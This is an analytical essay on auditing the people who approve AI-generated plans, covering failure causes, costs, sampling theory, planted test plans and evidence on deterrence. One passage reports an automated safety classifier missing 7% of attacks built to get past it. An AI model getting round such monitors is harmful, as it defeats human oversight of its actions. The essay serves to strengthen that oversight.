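Several problems can produce the same bad answers in an audit. One way to tell them apart is to give the plan to three colleagues who haven't seen it, with the same screen and 30 minutes that the reviewer had, and ask them the auditor's questions. Three people are too few to be conclusive, and they will probably read more carefully than usual because they know they will be questioned. But if even they can't explain the plan, the original reviewer's diligence is unlikely to be the main problem.

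The company can then show other colleagues what the screen left out, such as the contents of a script that the plan runs. If they understand the plan within 30 minutes, the cause was missing information, and the company should change the screen. Retraining the reviewer would not help, because even a skilled reviewer cannot tell what a script does from its name.

If colleagues with full information still fail after 30 minutes but succeed after two hours, the plan is too complex for the time allowed. The company can allow more time or have the AI system write a simpler plan, perhaps in stages that people approve separately. If the plan is split, five reviewers might each understand one harmless-looking stage while nobody notices what the stages do together, so one person should still be responsible for understanding the whole plan.

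If the colleagues succeed in 30 minutes, the next step is to check whether the reviewer had 30 minutes. At that rate, fifteen plans a week take seven and a half hours. If the reviewer's other duties leave only four, each plan gets 16 minutes, and training in careful reading won't fix the shortage. The company needs more reviewers or fewer plans, or it could let more low-risk plans run without approval. The last option loses little oversight if nobody was reading those plans properly anyway, and it gives reviewers more time for the plans that matter.

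The cause probably lies with the reviewer only if the plan, the screen and the workload were all reasonable. Even then, the reviewer may not have been careless. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether a lapse came from carelessness or from misunderstood instructions. A reviewer might have thought that approving a plan meant agreeing with its goal, and that somebody else was checking the steps. A short conversation can correct that. A reviewer who tried to understand the plan but didn't know what a database lock was needs training. A reviewer who knew the job, had the time and still didn't read the plan needs to be told plainly that this isn't acceptable, and may need to stop approving plans if it continues.

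These causes often combine. A reviewer with too many plans gets into the habit of skimming and may keep doing it after the workload falls. It makes sense to reduce the workload first and see whether the failures stop, because until then it's hard to tell neglect from a lack of time.

### Checking that the remedy worked

Bodkin and colleagues lift the restrictions only after auditors verify the required remedy in a follow-up. A research team can usefully show that it now understands a program it will keep working on. But a reviewer's next plan will be a new one, so explaining the failed plan correctly a week later mainly shows that the reviewer has studied it since.

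To check whether a change such as a training course has helped a reviewer, auditors should sample approvals the reviewer makes after the change. If the reviewer used to fail half the time, six clean audits in a row would be strong evidence of improvement, because without improvement they would happen only once in 64 tries. If the reviewer used to fail 20% of the time, six clean audits would happen 26% of the time without any improvement. A careful reviewer who failed an audit through bad luck has an 89% chance of passing the next six whatever the company does, so a manager could easily credit a training course that had no effect.

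A change to the screen or the plans is easier to test, because the company doesn't have to wait for new failures. It can randomly assign colleagues to see either the old version or the new one, and compare how well the two groups answer the same questions.

### When failures stop releases

Bodkin and colleagues want a failed audit to keep any system that depends on the work from going to customers, or even into internal use or testing, until the team has remedied the failure. They would also make an executive responsible for the remedy, with a deadline. For a conditional pass, the manager responsible for the work would take this role instead. Making an executive responsible for failures seems wise, since executives, unlike reviewers, can hire more people or redesign the approval screen.

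The consequences are greater for a more severe failure or a unit with a worse recent record. After repeated failures, or one that affects a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and it must withdraw the affected releases and adopt additional safeguards. If failures are widespread, the company must revise its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages serious risks.

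They leave each company's framework to define these steps in detail, and give no number for "repeated" failures. A low limit would punish groups for being audited often. With 60 audits a quarter, a group with a 2% failure rate has a 34% chance of two or more failures, so a limit of two would suspend it about every third quarter. A limit of five would suspend that group in less than 1% of quarters, and would still catch a group with a 10% failure rate in 73% of them. A single failure on a plan that could destroy the company's records may justify suspension because of the danger, even though it proves little about the group.

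A suspended research unit can postpone a release, but the ten reviewers in the running example receive new plans every day. If all approvals stopped, managers would soon look for ways around the rule. A more workable version might stop the group from approving one kind of plan on its own, and require a second reviewer from another group until the remedy has worked.

Unless the review board upholds an appeal, research and engineering leaders enforce the restrictions, and auditors monitor whether they do. Enforcement is a weak point because the same leaders usually want the release to go ahead. The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose wouldn't test enforcement, since it includes no binding restrictions.

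### Protecting reviewers from blame

Reviewers may take the blame for AI systems they couldn't control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, in which operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Management had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter that clogged at the start. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make serious mistakes, but retraining them wouldn't have given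 them the missing indicator.

Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, is even closer to the approval of AI plans. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A company would do the same to its reviewers if it considered its approval process sound whenever a plan had been on a reviewer's screen for 30 minutes.

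Bodkin and colleagues respond to this objection by saying that researchers are supposed to understand and control what they build. They also point to the team's shared responsibility and to a ban on disciplining or retaliating against individuals. They add that audits help people counteract the pressure to delegate ever more work to AI.

The reply is fairly convincing for research teams, but less so for a reviewer who approves plans alone. Such a reviewer didn't write the plan, often can't control how many plans arrive, and has no teammates to share the responsibility. The ban on discipline still applies, but it can't stop colleagues from resenting the person whose failed audit held up their release. Managers also receive the audit report, and some will find it hard to ignore when they write the reviewer's appraisal.

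The company can do several things to make sure reviewers who fail an audit are actually protected. Every report on a failed audit could state how many plans the reviewer had that week, how much time they had for each, and whether colleagues understood the same plan. The report to management could leave out the reviewer's name after a first failure, though in a group of ten, many people will guess who it was. If the company takes someone off approvals for safety reasons, it should leave their pay and grade unchanged, or the ban on discipline will offer little protection.

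It also helps to find the cause of a failure before publicly blaming anyone. Elish contrasts Three Mile Island with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the Therac-25's computer rather than the technicians, and she thinks one reason is that the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

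The ban covers failures of understanding, and extending it to lying would be a mistake. A reviewer who secretly has an AI system supply the answers during an audit, or who reports a check that never took place, has deceived the company. The PCAOB makes a similar distinction and says that an irregularity ordinarily calls for a broader investigation than an error. Here that would mean reopening everything the reviewer had vouched for, even after a single failed audit.

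## What the audits cost in time and throughput

A deep audit takes an auditor's and a reviewer's time, and sometimes it delays a plan. In the running example, the auditor spends an hour preparing and writing the report and another hour meeting with the reviewer. If the failure rate is 5%, it takes 59 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Those audits take 118 auditor hours and 59 reviewer hours, for a total of 177 hours, which adds 18% to the 1,000 hours of reviewing.

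The real cost will be higher, because failing grades lead to more work and auditors need training. If we assume, as before, that auditors recognise 70% of failures and wrongly fail 5% of the reviewers who understood, they will give about five failing grades, and a second auditor will uphold about two. The table adds the follow-up work recommended earlier. Its figures for checking and training are guesses.

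| Work in one quarter | Hours |
|---|---|
| Auditors prepare, conduct and write up 59 audits | 118 |
| Reviewers attend 59 meetings | 59 |
| A second auditor checks five failing grades (2 hours each) | 10 |
| Colleagues review the five plans again | 2.5 |
| Auditors examine six more approvals from each of two reviewers | 36 |
| Two auditors train for 40 hours each, spread over a year | 20 |
| Total | about 245 |

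The company should expect to spend about 25% of its reviewing time on audits, not 18%. Reopening all the other plans that one reviewer approved that quarter would add 97 hours. The total also depends heavily on the assumed 3 hours per audit, which include only one hour to study the plan, choose questions and write a report that backs each claim with evidence. If that work took three hours, each audit would take five, and the 59 audits alone would take 295 hours.

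Finding individual weak reviewers takes much more time than finding a problem in the group. To have a 95% chance of catching a reviewer who fails to understand 10% of the plans they approve, auditors need to check about 27 of that reviewer's 200 approvals. Doing this for ten reviewers takes 810 hours, in which a second person could instead read 1,620 of the 2,000 plans.

### Lost reviewing time and held plans

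Reviewers could review 118 plans in the 59 hours they spend in meetings. If they have no spare time, either the queue grows by that many plans a quarter or they spend about 28 minutes on each plan instead of 30. Losing two minutes probably does little harm. But auditing every reviewer 27 times would cut the average to 22 minutes, which might cause some of the failures the audits are meant to find.

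Only audits held before execution cause delays. If 40 irreversible plans a quarter each wait two and a half working days, about 1.5 plans are waiting at any time (40 plans ÷ 65 working days × 2.5 days). These waits will usually be harmless, since people can work on something else. But if each one wastes four hours of somebody's time, the total is 160 hours, more than the 120 hours that the audits themselves take.

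### Why auditing a research project costs far more

The only published estimate of how long comprehension audits take seems to be for a pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months and conduct about two audits a week. The estimate for 22 audits is about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory staff's time. That is about 52 hours per audit, 17 times the figure in the running example.

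The estimate leaves out onboarding and the work of giving auditors access to internal systems. At 40 hours a week, two weeks of onboarding for two auditors would add 160 hours, or about 7 hours per audit.

Most of this time goes into preparation. A ninety-minute meeting between two auditors and four staff members uses only 9 of the 52 hours. A single research contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or hundreds of AI agents running at once, and the auditors have to study its design, experiments, results and history before they can ask good questions. They also spend part of each week watching metrics and looking for work to audit, so an extra audit might take less than 52 hours. A routine programme with one auditor per meeting would also take less time, since the pilot uses two partly to measure whether they agree.

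Auditing a research project takes little time relative to the work it covers. If five people spent three months on the project, they worked about 2,500 hours, and a 52-hour audit is 2% of that. By contrast, a 3-hour audit of a plan takes six times as long as the review it checks. Bodkin and colleagues think the overhead is well worth it for the leading AI laboratories, but that the method may be hard to extend to AI research more broadly because it needs investment and scarce expertise.

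Covering several plans in one meeting may not reduce the time needed to get the same amount of information. Three plans from the same reviewer on the same day might take 6 hours instead of 9. But if one reviewer's approvals on one day resemble each other as much as in the earlier example of clustering (r = 0.3), the three audits provide only as much information as about 1.9 independent ones. That is 3.2 hours per independent audit, compared with 3 hours for separate meetings.

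All these figures are guesses until someone runs a pilot. Bodkin and colleagues would consider their pilot to have met its time goals if preparation took no longer than budgeted in 90% of audits and at least 90% of meetings took place on schedule. They would also survey participants about how much time the audits took.

### A five-minute quiz on every approval

The company could give reviewers a five-minute quiz on all 2,000 approvals in 167 hours, about the same time as 59 deep audits. Suppose each quiz has four multiple-choice questions and a reviewer needs at least three right answers to pass. A careful reviewer who gets each question right 90% of the time would pass 95% of quizzes, while one who skims the plans and gets each question right half the time would pass 31%.

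If reviewers failed to understand 100 of the 2,000 plans, the quizzes would flag about 69 of them, along with 99 plans that reviewers did understand. A second person could read all 168 before any of them ran, which would take 84 hours. The 59 deep audits would catch about two failures, usually after the plans had run. The quizzes look far better for stopping bad plans.

But those results assume that reviewers answer honestly. If hurried reviewers let an AI assistant answer, the quiz will miss the people it was meant to catch and flag mainly honest people who did badly that day. The quiz also gives full marks for plausible guesses that an auditor's follow-up questions would expose. Writing 8,000 questions a quarter would take 500 hours at 15 minutes a plan, so in practice an AI system would write them, and people would have to check at least some of its work.

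A deep audit is harder to fake than a quiz and gives the company some idea of why a reviewer failed, which it needs to fix the problem. The two methods work well together. The company could quiz reviewers on only the 500 plans with the highest stakes, which takes 42 hours, and do 45 random deep audits, which take 135, again for a total of 177 hours. The 45 audits still give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 5%, and about 11 of them will cover plans that also had a quiz. If several reviewers pass the quiz and then fail the audit, the company should stop trusting the quiz.

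### Deming's all-or-none rule

The most serious objection to auditing a sample comes from the American statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. He argued that a factory receiving parts should inspect either all of them or none. Let p be the share of faulty parts, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of letting one faulty part through. If the factory inspects a random fraction f of the parts, the average cost per part is

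f × k₁ + (1 − f) × p × k₂

Each part that the factory inspects costs k₁, and each part it doesn't inspect costs p × k₂ on average. The factory therefore spends least by inspecting every part if k₁ is smaller, and no parts if p × k₂ is smaller. Inspecting only a sample is never cheaper than both of these options, and it ties with them only when p is exactly k₁ ÷ k₂.

Deming gives the example of a company that made hard disks from aluminium blanks. It inspected 65 blanks in each batch of 1,000, and about 2.5% were faulty. Inspecting a blank cost 7 cents, while using a faulty one wasted $11 of work. The sampling plan cost the company 39 cents per blank, including some losses that no inspection could prevent. Inspecting none of the blanks would have cost 40 cents per blank, so sampling was hardly better than doing nothing. Inspecting all of them would have cost 20 cents per blank.

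He also gives a proof that he finds astonishing. If each part has the same chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the number of faulty parts in a sample is unrelated to the number in the rest of the batch. Rejecting batches because of bad samples then works no better than rejecting them by coin toss. Likewise, if reviewers were known to fail 5% of the time at random, finding four failures in 59 audits would give no reason to expect a failure rate above 5% among the other 1,941 approvals.

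If 5% of approvals fail and each audit takes 3 hours, auditors spend an average of 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60 hours, for each comprehension failure they find. The company should audit every approval if missing one of these failures would waste more than 60 hours on average, and otherwise audit none. If only 2% of misunderstood plans contain a serious fault, as assumed earlier, a serious fault would have to waste more than 3,000 hours to justify auditing every approval.

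Even that is too favourable to audits, because Deming's formula assumes that inspection catches the fault in time, and most audits happen after the plan has run. If a half-hour second reading caught faults equally well, it would be worth doing for any plan where a serious fault would lose the company more than 500 hours. So by Deming's argument, random audits are not worth doing as a way of filtering out bad plans, and the company needs another reason to do them.

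### Three replies to Deming

One reason to sample is that the company doesn't know p. It can't apply Deming's rule without knowing which side of the threshold p is on, and a random sample is the least time-consuming way to find out. Deming accepts that a large sample from a large batch gives information about the rest of the batch when the aim is to estimate quality.

An example shows what this information can be worth. Suppose a serious fault wastes 200 hours and one misunderstood plan in 50 causes one, so each misunderstood plan wastes 4 hours on average. Suppose also that a second reading of every plan would prevent all of this loss. Each reading takes half an hour, for a total of 1,000 hours a quarter, so the readings save time overall if the failure rate is above 12.5% (0.5 ÷ 4). The company thinks its rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%.

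Without second readings, the company loses 80 hours a quarter if the rate is 1% and 1,600 if it is 20%, an average of 840. Second readings would take 1,000 hours, so without more information the company should skip them. If 59 audits could always show which rate was correct, the company would lose 80 hours at 1% and use 1,000 on second readings at 20%, an average of 540. The audits themselves take 177 hours, bringing the total to 717 and saving 123 hours in the first quarter alone. With the imperfect auditors assumed above, the saving shrinks to about 80 hours. If the company had already been fairly sure that the rate was 1%, the audits would have been a waste of time, as Deming would expect.

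The company may not know k₂ either. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but points out that the cost of accepting a faulty part is hard to assess, since most of it is damage to the company's reputation. A comprehension audit doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't measure what bad plans cost.

The second reply is that p drifts, for example when the developer releases a new version of the AI system, a deadline approaches, or two experienced reviewers leave. Deming's rule works only for a process in "statistical control", meaning that its results vary at random around a steady level. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) writes that manufacturing processes reach this state only when people remove the causes of unusual variation one at a time, and that until then nobody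 can rationally predict how the process will perform.

Papadakis, who applied the rule to several manufacturing cases, calls continuous monitoring a critical assumption. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a consultancy's guide to the rule, adds that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is under control. A random sample of audits does something similar.

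Deming would not accept drift as a general reason for sampling, though. If quality is badly out of control and swings from one side of the threshold to the other, he recommends inspecting everything or using a special set of rules, then working with the supplier to stabilize it. Auditing 59 approvals a quarter is also a fairly poor way to detect a rise in failures. A standard control chart flags results more than three standard deviations from the usual level, so a group that usually fails 5% of audits would be flagged at eight failures in 59. If the failure rate jumped to 20%, the chart would flag it in the same quarter 93% of the time, assuming the audits were graded correctly. If the rate only doubled to 10%, the chance would be 23% a quarter, so the company might not notice for a year.

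The third reply is that p depends on the audits. Reviewers may read more carefully if they know they might be audited, whereas the prospect of inspection doesn't improve an aluminium blank. Whether reviewers do this is a separate question, but we can calculate how large the effect would need to be. If a misunderstood plan wastes 4 hours on average, the audits must prevent about 44 of the quarter's 100 failures to save the 177 hours they take. If it wastes 60 hours, preventing three is enough.

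The first reply is the strongest of the three because it holds even if audits change nobody's behaviour. It also justifies doing fewer audits once they have shown a low, steady failure rate for several quarters.

### Planted plans

A planted plan is one with a known serious fault that the company puts into the review queue and never executes. If a reviewer approves it, they have missed the fault, and the company doesn't need to hold a meeting to find that out.

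Airports have long tested baggage screeners with fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds stored X-ray images of guns, bombs or knives to the images of passengers' bags. Real threats are very rare, and earlier research found that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they become more inclined to say that nothing is there. Adding fake threats makes targets more common and gives screeners regular feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of the fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

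Reviewers of AI plans have a similar problem if serious faults are rare. Suppose 2% of plans contain one, so that a reviewer sees four such plans in a quarter. Giving each reviewer six more plans with serious faults planted in them would raise the share to about 5%. Reviewing these would take the ten reviewers 30 hours in all. If each planted plan takes two hours to write and everyone gets the same six, the total is 42 hours, about a quarter of the time that 59 deep audits take. If each reviewer needs six different plans because colleagues talk to each other, the total rises to 150 hours.

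Screeners caught 88% of the fake threats at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, while testers in Anthropic's trial caught 13.6% of the planted commands. The gap doesn't prove that regular testing keeps people alert, because the screeners were trained professionals whose whole job was to look for threats. Some of them may also have recognised the fakes as fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags.

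Planted plans could go wrong in the same way, and careful reviewers would be the most likely to notice. If an invented plan mentions a database that doesn't exist, only a reviewer who looks it up will find out. It is probably better to change one step in a real plan, for example by moving the deletion before the check. The approval system must then block the altered version whatever the reviewer decides, and someone must review the real plan.

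Like the trial with planted commands, planted plans measure whether reviewers catch certain faults, not whether they understand a plan. The company must also count how often each reviewer rejects sound plans, or someone who rejects everything will get a perfect score. It can ask reviewers to explain each rejection, but if a reviewer approves a planted plan, the company won't know whether they skimmed it, misread it or lacked some knowledge. Planted plans also cover only the faults somebody thought to plant. They are a quick and useful addition to deep audits, but not a replacement.

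### Using the hours to have people approve less

The company could also spend its effort on reducing the number of approvals, with automated checks handling routine plans and people deciding only the few that matter most. Anthropic makes a similar case for the automated classifier in Claude Code. In its trial, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

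Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved actions themselves, 6.3% of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% when the classifier was used. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often harm occurs in each mode overall. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of the attacks that the AI safety company Apollo Research had designed to get past it, though Anthropic warns that these were harsher than normal use.

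Mitchell and colleagues give reasons for and against asking people for approval less often. People who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. But people also lose the ability to step in when a system rarely needs them, an effect known since the 1980s as an irony of automation. A reviewer who sees only two difficult plans a week may be rested but out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people through oversight work and taking steps to preserve their skills, both of which would use up some of the hours saved.

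Bodkin and colleagues reply that automated review can't replace human understanding without proof that it is adequate. They note that even a research group and a startup that want to fully automate AI research acknowledge that making it safe is an unsolved problem. This is a good reason to keep people responsible for AI research and for plans that could cause a disaster. It is less convincing for routine plans, because nobody has shown that human review of those is adequate either.

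Combining automated checks with human review and audits could take less time than reviewing does now. Suppose 1,400 of the 2,000 plans are routine and are checked automatically. Reviewers could then spend a full hour on each of the other 600, and auditors could still do 59 deep audits, for a total of 777 hours compared with the current 1,000. For another 30 hours, people could read a random 59 of the plans that the automated check had approved. Even if they found no serious faults, up to 5% of the 1,400 plans, or about 70, might still contain one. The company should therefore rely on the automated check only for plans whose faults it could tolerate discovering late.

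## Whether the prospect of an audit makes reviewers read

Random audits would be much more useful if the prospect of one made reviewers read plans they would otherwise skim. In the running example, if each comprehension failure wastes 4 hours, deterrence alone would have to prevent about 44 of the quarter's 100 failures to save as much time as the 59 audits take. Experiments in other fields suggest that the threat of an audit changes behaviour, but not everybody's, and perhaps not by that much.

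### When reading pays

Suppose a reviewer can skim a plan in 5 minutes instead of reading it in 30, and cares only about saving time. Reading is then the better choice if

audit rate × sensitivity × consequence > effort saved

The consequence of failing an audit is measured here in the hours of effort a reviewer would give to avoid failing. At an audit rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 70%, a reviewer who skims a plan has a 2.1% chance of failing an audit on it. Skimming saves 25 minutes, so for reading to be worthwhile, the consequence must exceed 25 ÷ 0.021 minutes, or about 20 hours.

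| Audit rate | Audits per quarter | Hours the audits take | Consequence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 60 | 60 hours |
| 3% | 60 | 180 | 20 hours |
| 10% | 200 | 600 | 6 hours |
| 25% | 500 | 1,500 | 2.4 hours |
| 100% | 2,000 | 6,000 | 36 minutes |

Twenty hours is half a working week, which is little compared with losing a promotion but a lot for a company that has promised not to punish anyone.

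The formula assumes that a reviewer who skims never understands the plan. If reviewers who skim understand half of all plans, their chance of a failing grade halves and the required consequence doubles from 20 hours to 40. Mistaken grades also weaken the incentive, because a reviewer who reads everything may still fail. If auditors wrongly fail 5% of reviewers who understood, the required consequence rises from 20 hours to about 21.

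Most people care about more than saving time. Suppose a plan needs an extra 25 minutes of reading, and a reviewer would spend 20 of them out of professional pride. The audit then has to motivate only the last 5 minutes, and a consequence worth 4 hours is enough. Audits can therefore influence conscientious but busy reviewers much more easily than cynical ones.

### Skimming over a whole quarter

The 2.1% chance applies to each approval, and a reviewer who approves 200 plans a quarter faces about six audits. The table shows how likely reviewers are to fail at least one or at least two of the six, if auditors recognise 70% of failures and never fail anyone wrongly.

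| Share of plans skimmed | Hours saved | Fails at least one audit | Fails at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83 | over 99% | 99% |
| Half | 42 | 92% | 68% |
| A tenth | 8 | 35% | 6% |

A reviewer who skims every plan is almost certain to fail, while one who skims a tenth of them will probably get through the quarter without a failing grade. The audits are therefore much better at deterring constant skimming than occasional skimming.

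The result also depends on whether the consequence grows with each failure. Suppose the company imposes a single consequence, equivalent to losing 30 hours, on anyone who fails at least one audit. Skimming a tenth of plans no longer benefits the reviewer, because it saves 8 hours but carries a 35% chance of losing 30, an expected loss of about 11 hours. Skimming every plan still benefits the reviewer, who saves 83 hours and loses 30. A reviewer who expects to fail an audit anyway faces no further consequence for skimming the rest.

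One failed audit is weak evidence about a reviewer, so a company should usually wait for a second before it restricts that person's approvals. This protects careful reviewers from bad luck, but it also weakens the deterrent for people who skim occasionally. A reviewer who skims a tenth of plans has only a 6% chance of failing twice in a quarter, so the consequence would have to be as bad as losing about 137 hours to outweigh the time saved by skimming.

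### Why some skimming remains

So far the audit rate has been fixed, but the company can change it. If reviewers read every plan, the company finds no failures and is tempted to stop auditing. Without audits, reviewers are better off skimming. If they all skim, the company has good reason to audit heavily, and reviewers are then better off reading again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. If each side always does the same thing, one of them can gain by changing.

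The game does have an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. Both sides vary what they do at random. The company audits just often enough that skimming and reading are equally attractive to reviewers, and reviewers skim just often enough that an audit is barely worth its time to the company:

audit rate = effort saved ÷ (sensitivity × consequence)

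share of plans skimmed = time per audit ÷ (sensitivity × value of catching a skimmed plan)

Suppose a reviewer would work 20 hours to avoid failing an audit, and catching one skimmed plan saves the company 60 hours because the company then fixes the cause. Then the company audits about 3% of plans, and reviewers skim about 7% of them (3 ÷ (0.7 × 60)).

The second formula doesn't include the consequence. If the company doubles the consequence to 40 hours, the audit rate falls to 1.5% and reviewers still skim 7% of plans. In this model, a harsher consequence saves the auditors' time but doesn't get more plans read. Cutting the length of an audit from 3 hours to 1.5 does get more plans read, lowering the share skimmed to about 3.6%.

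This result assumes that the company decides each time whether the next audit is worthwhile. If it commits to a rate slightly above 3% and keeps to it, a calculating reviewer would always read the plans. Keeping to the rate is hard, because managers will see audit after audit that finds nothing. A company that audits only to learn its failure rate can reasonably cut back after several clean quarters, but one that relies on audits to deter skimming can't. It might have someone outside the reviewing department set the rate for a year at a time.

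### Experiments with audits in other fields

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages received their funding but before they started building, Olken arranged for some of them to be told that an audit was certain. Engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. They also surveyed local prices and wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent.

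In villages without a promised audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main items in the road was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this share by about 8 percentage points, or roughly 30%. The size of the effect is uncertain, since one analysis of the road data gives a reduction of only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the improvement. Auditors visited some villages during construction and others only after the engineers had finished measuring, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. If the auditors' corrections had caused the improvement, the villages with early visits should have done better.

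Almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages where an audit was certain. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural lapses, such as missing receipts, rather than proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare. The main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The threat worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6%.

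If audits reduced comprehension failures by the same 30%, they would prevent 30 of the 100 in the running example, short of the 44 needed. Olken's result also came from audits that were certain to happen, while each approval has a 3% chance of being audited. But the temptation differs too, since skimming a plan saves a reviewer 25 minutes, while village officials could pocket a substantial sum.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger experiment on Danish income tax. Inspectors thoroughly audited half of a sample of over 40,000 people and did not audit the other half. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit. The letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit.

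The audits themselves also affected what people reported afterwards. According to a working version of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, the audited group's reported net income rose by 2,554 kroner more per person than the other group's. That difference was 45% of the average correction inspectors had made to the audited group's income the year before.

Almost all of the tax evasion involved income that only the taxpayer reported. The abstract of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives an evasion rate of 37% for this income, and 0.3% for income that third parties, such as employers, also reported. The Danish audits had a large effect on self-employment income and little or no effect on income that third parties reported. An approval is like self-reported income, because usually only the reviewer knows whether they read the plan. Skimming is therefore easy, but audits could do a lot to reduce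 it.

Reviewers may react less than Danish taxpayers did, because they will know that the company chooses approvals at random. The Danes didn't know their audits were random, and inspectors usually contacted them only after finding a likely problem, so they could reasonably conclude that the authorities were watching them. An earlier American study used audits that taxpayers knew were random and part of a special study, and it found no significant effect on later reporting. A reviewer can learn from a random audit only how searching the questions are, not how likely another audit is.

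Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, studied the work most similar to reviewing. Call-centre employees asked people for donations by phone, and the company called back some of the people who had supposedly agreed to give to check that they had. The experiment varied how closely the company monitored its employees. A significant fraction of employees behaved like "rational cheaters", who shirk when they gain more from it than they lose. But a substantial proportion didn't respond to changes in monitoring, and whether employees responded was related to how well they thought their employer treated them.

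Like reviewers, these employees did many small tasks for one employer, who could check only some of the tasks. If a company's reviewers vary as much as these employees did, a higher audit rate will change what some reviewers do but not others, including many who would have read the plans anyway. The overall effect then depends mainly on how many reviewers would change their behavior, and six audits per person are too few to determine that.

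### Feeling accountable to someone

Bodkin and colleagues report that in the 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking. This experiment is closer to reviewing AI plans than the evidence on roads or taxes is, because it concerns the same failing.

However, feeling accountable differs from knowing that one approval in 33 will be audited. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever their employer does. Announcing audits may not make reviewers feel more accountable.

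The testers in Anthropic's trial with planted commands knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, and still missed most of the dangerous commands. The trial had no comparison group of testers who thought nobody was watching, and its testers didn't expect to have to explain their decisions afterwards, so it doesn't show that accountability fails. But it does suggest that a vague sense of being assessed isn't enough, and that a company should tell its reviewers exactly what auditors will ask about.

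None of these experiments involved people who approve AI plans. They make it plausible that audits would deter some rubber-stamping, but a company can't use them to estimate how much.

### What weakens the threat

Reviewers respond to the audit rate they perceive, which may differ from the true rate. At a true rate of 1%, a reviewer who approves 200 plans in a quarter has a 13% chance of not being audited at all, and may conclude that audits hardly ever happen. At 3%, that chance is only about 0.2%. The simplest remedy is to announce the rate and report each quarter how many audits took place. In Olken's study, government auditors visited one randomly chosen village in each subdistrict early on, mainly to show the other villages that the threat of an audit was real.

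Reviewers' beliefs about the auditor's skill matter as much as their beliefs about how likely an audit is. The working version of *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* describes the perceived chance of detection as the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the problem. A reviewer who bluffs through an easy audit learns that audits are unlikely to find problems, and will probably tell colleagues. A bad audit can therefore weaken deterrence more than having no audit.

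Some people also relax just after an audit because they think another is unlikely to follow soon. Tax researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a shell never lands in the same place twice. The effect isn't inevitable, since the Danish taxpayers reported more income after an audit. When audits are drawn independently at random, a recent audit doesn't make another less likely. An occasional second audit within the same week, which random draws will produce anyway, would be the best way to show reviewers this.

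Reviewers can also shift to behaviour that nobody audits. In Olken's villages, officials who expected an audit gave more of the project's jobs to members of their own families, a practice the auditors didn't check. Reviewers could similarly reject plans without reading them. Because the audits sample only approvals, a reviewer who rejects every long plan with a request for "more detail" saves time and can't fail an audit on those plans. Reviewers might also leave difficult plans in the queue for a colleague. The company should watch for both, and auditors could also ask reviewers about a few rejections.

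Auditors may go easy on people too. A second auditor should check every failing grade, but if nobody checks passing grades, an auditor can most easily avoid trouble by passing everyone. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a worse version of this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. The experiment randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people re-measure a random selection of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

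The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the repeat measurements contributed. But the factories did respond to better auditors, even though the pollution standards hadn't changed. In the running example, a second auditor could check six randomly chosen passing grades a quarter from recordings, which would take 12 hours at 2 hours each.

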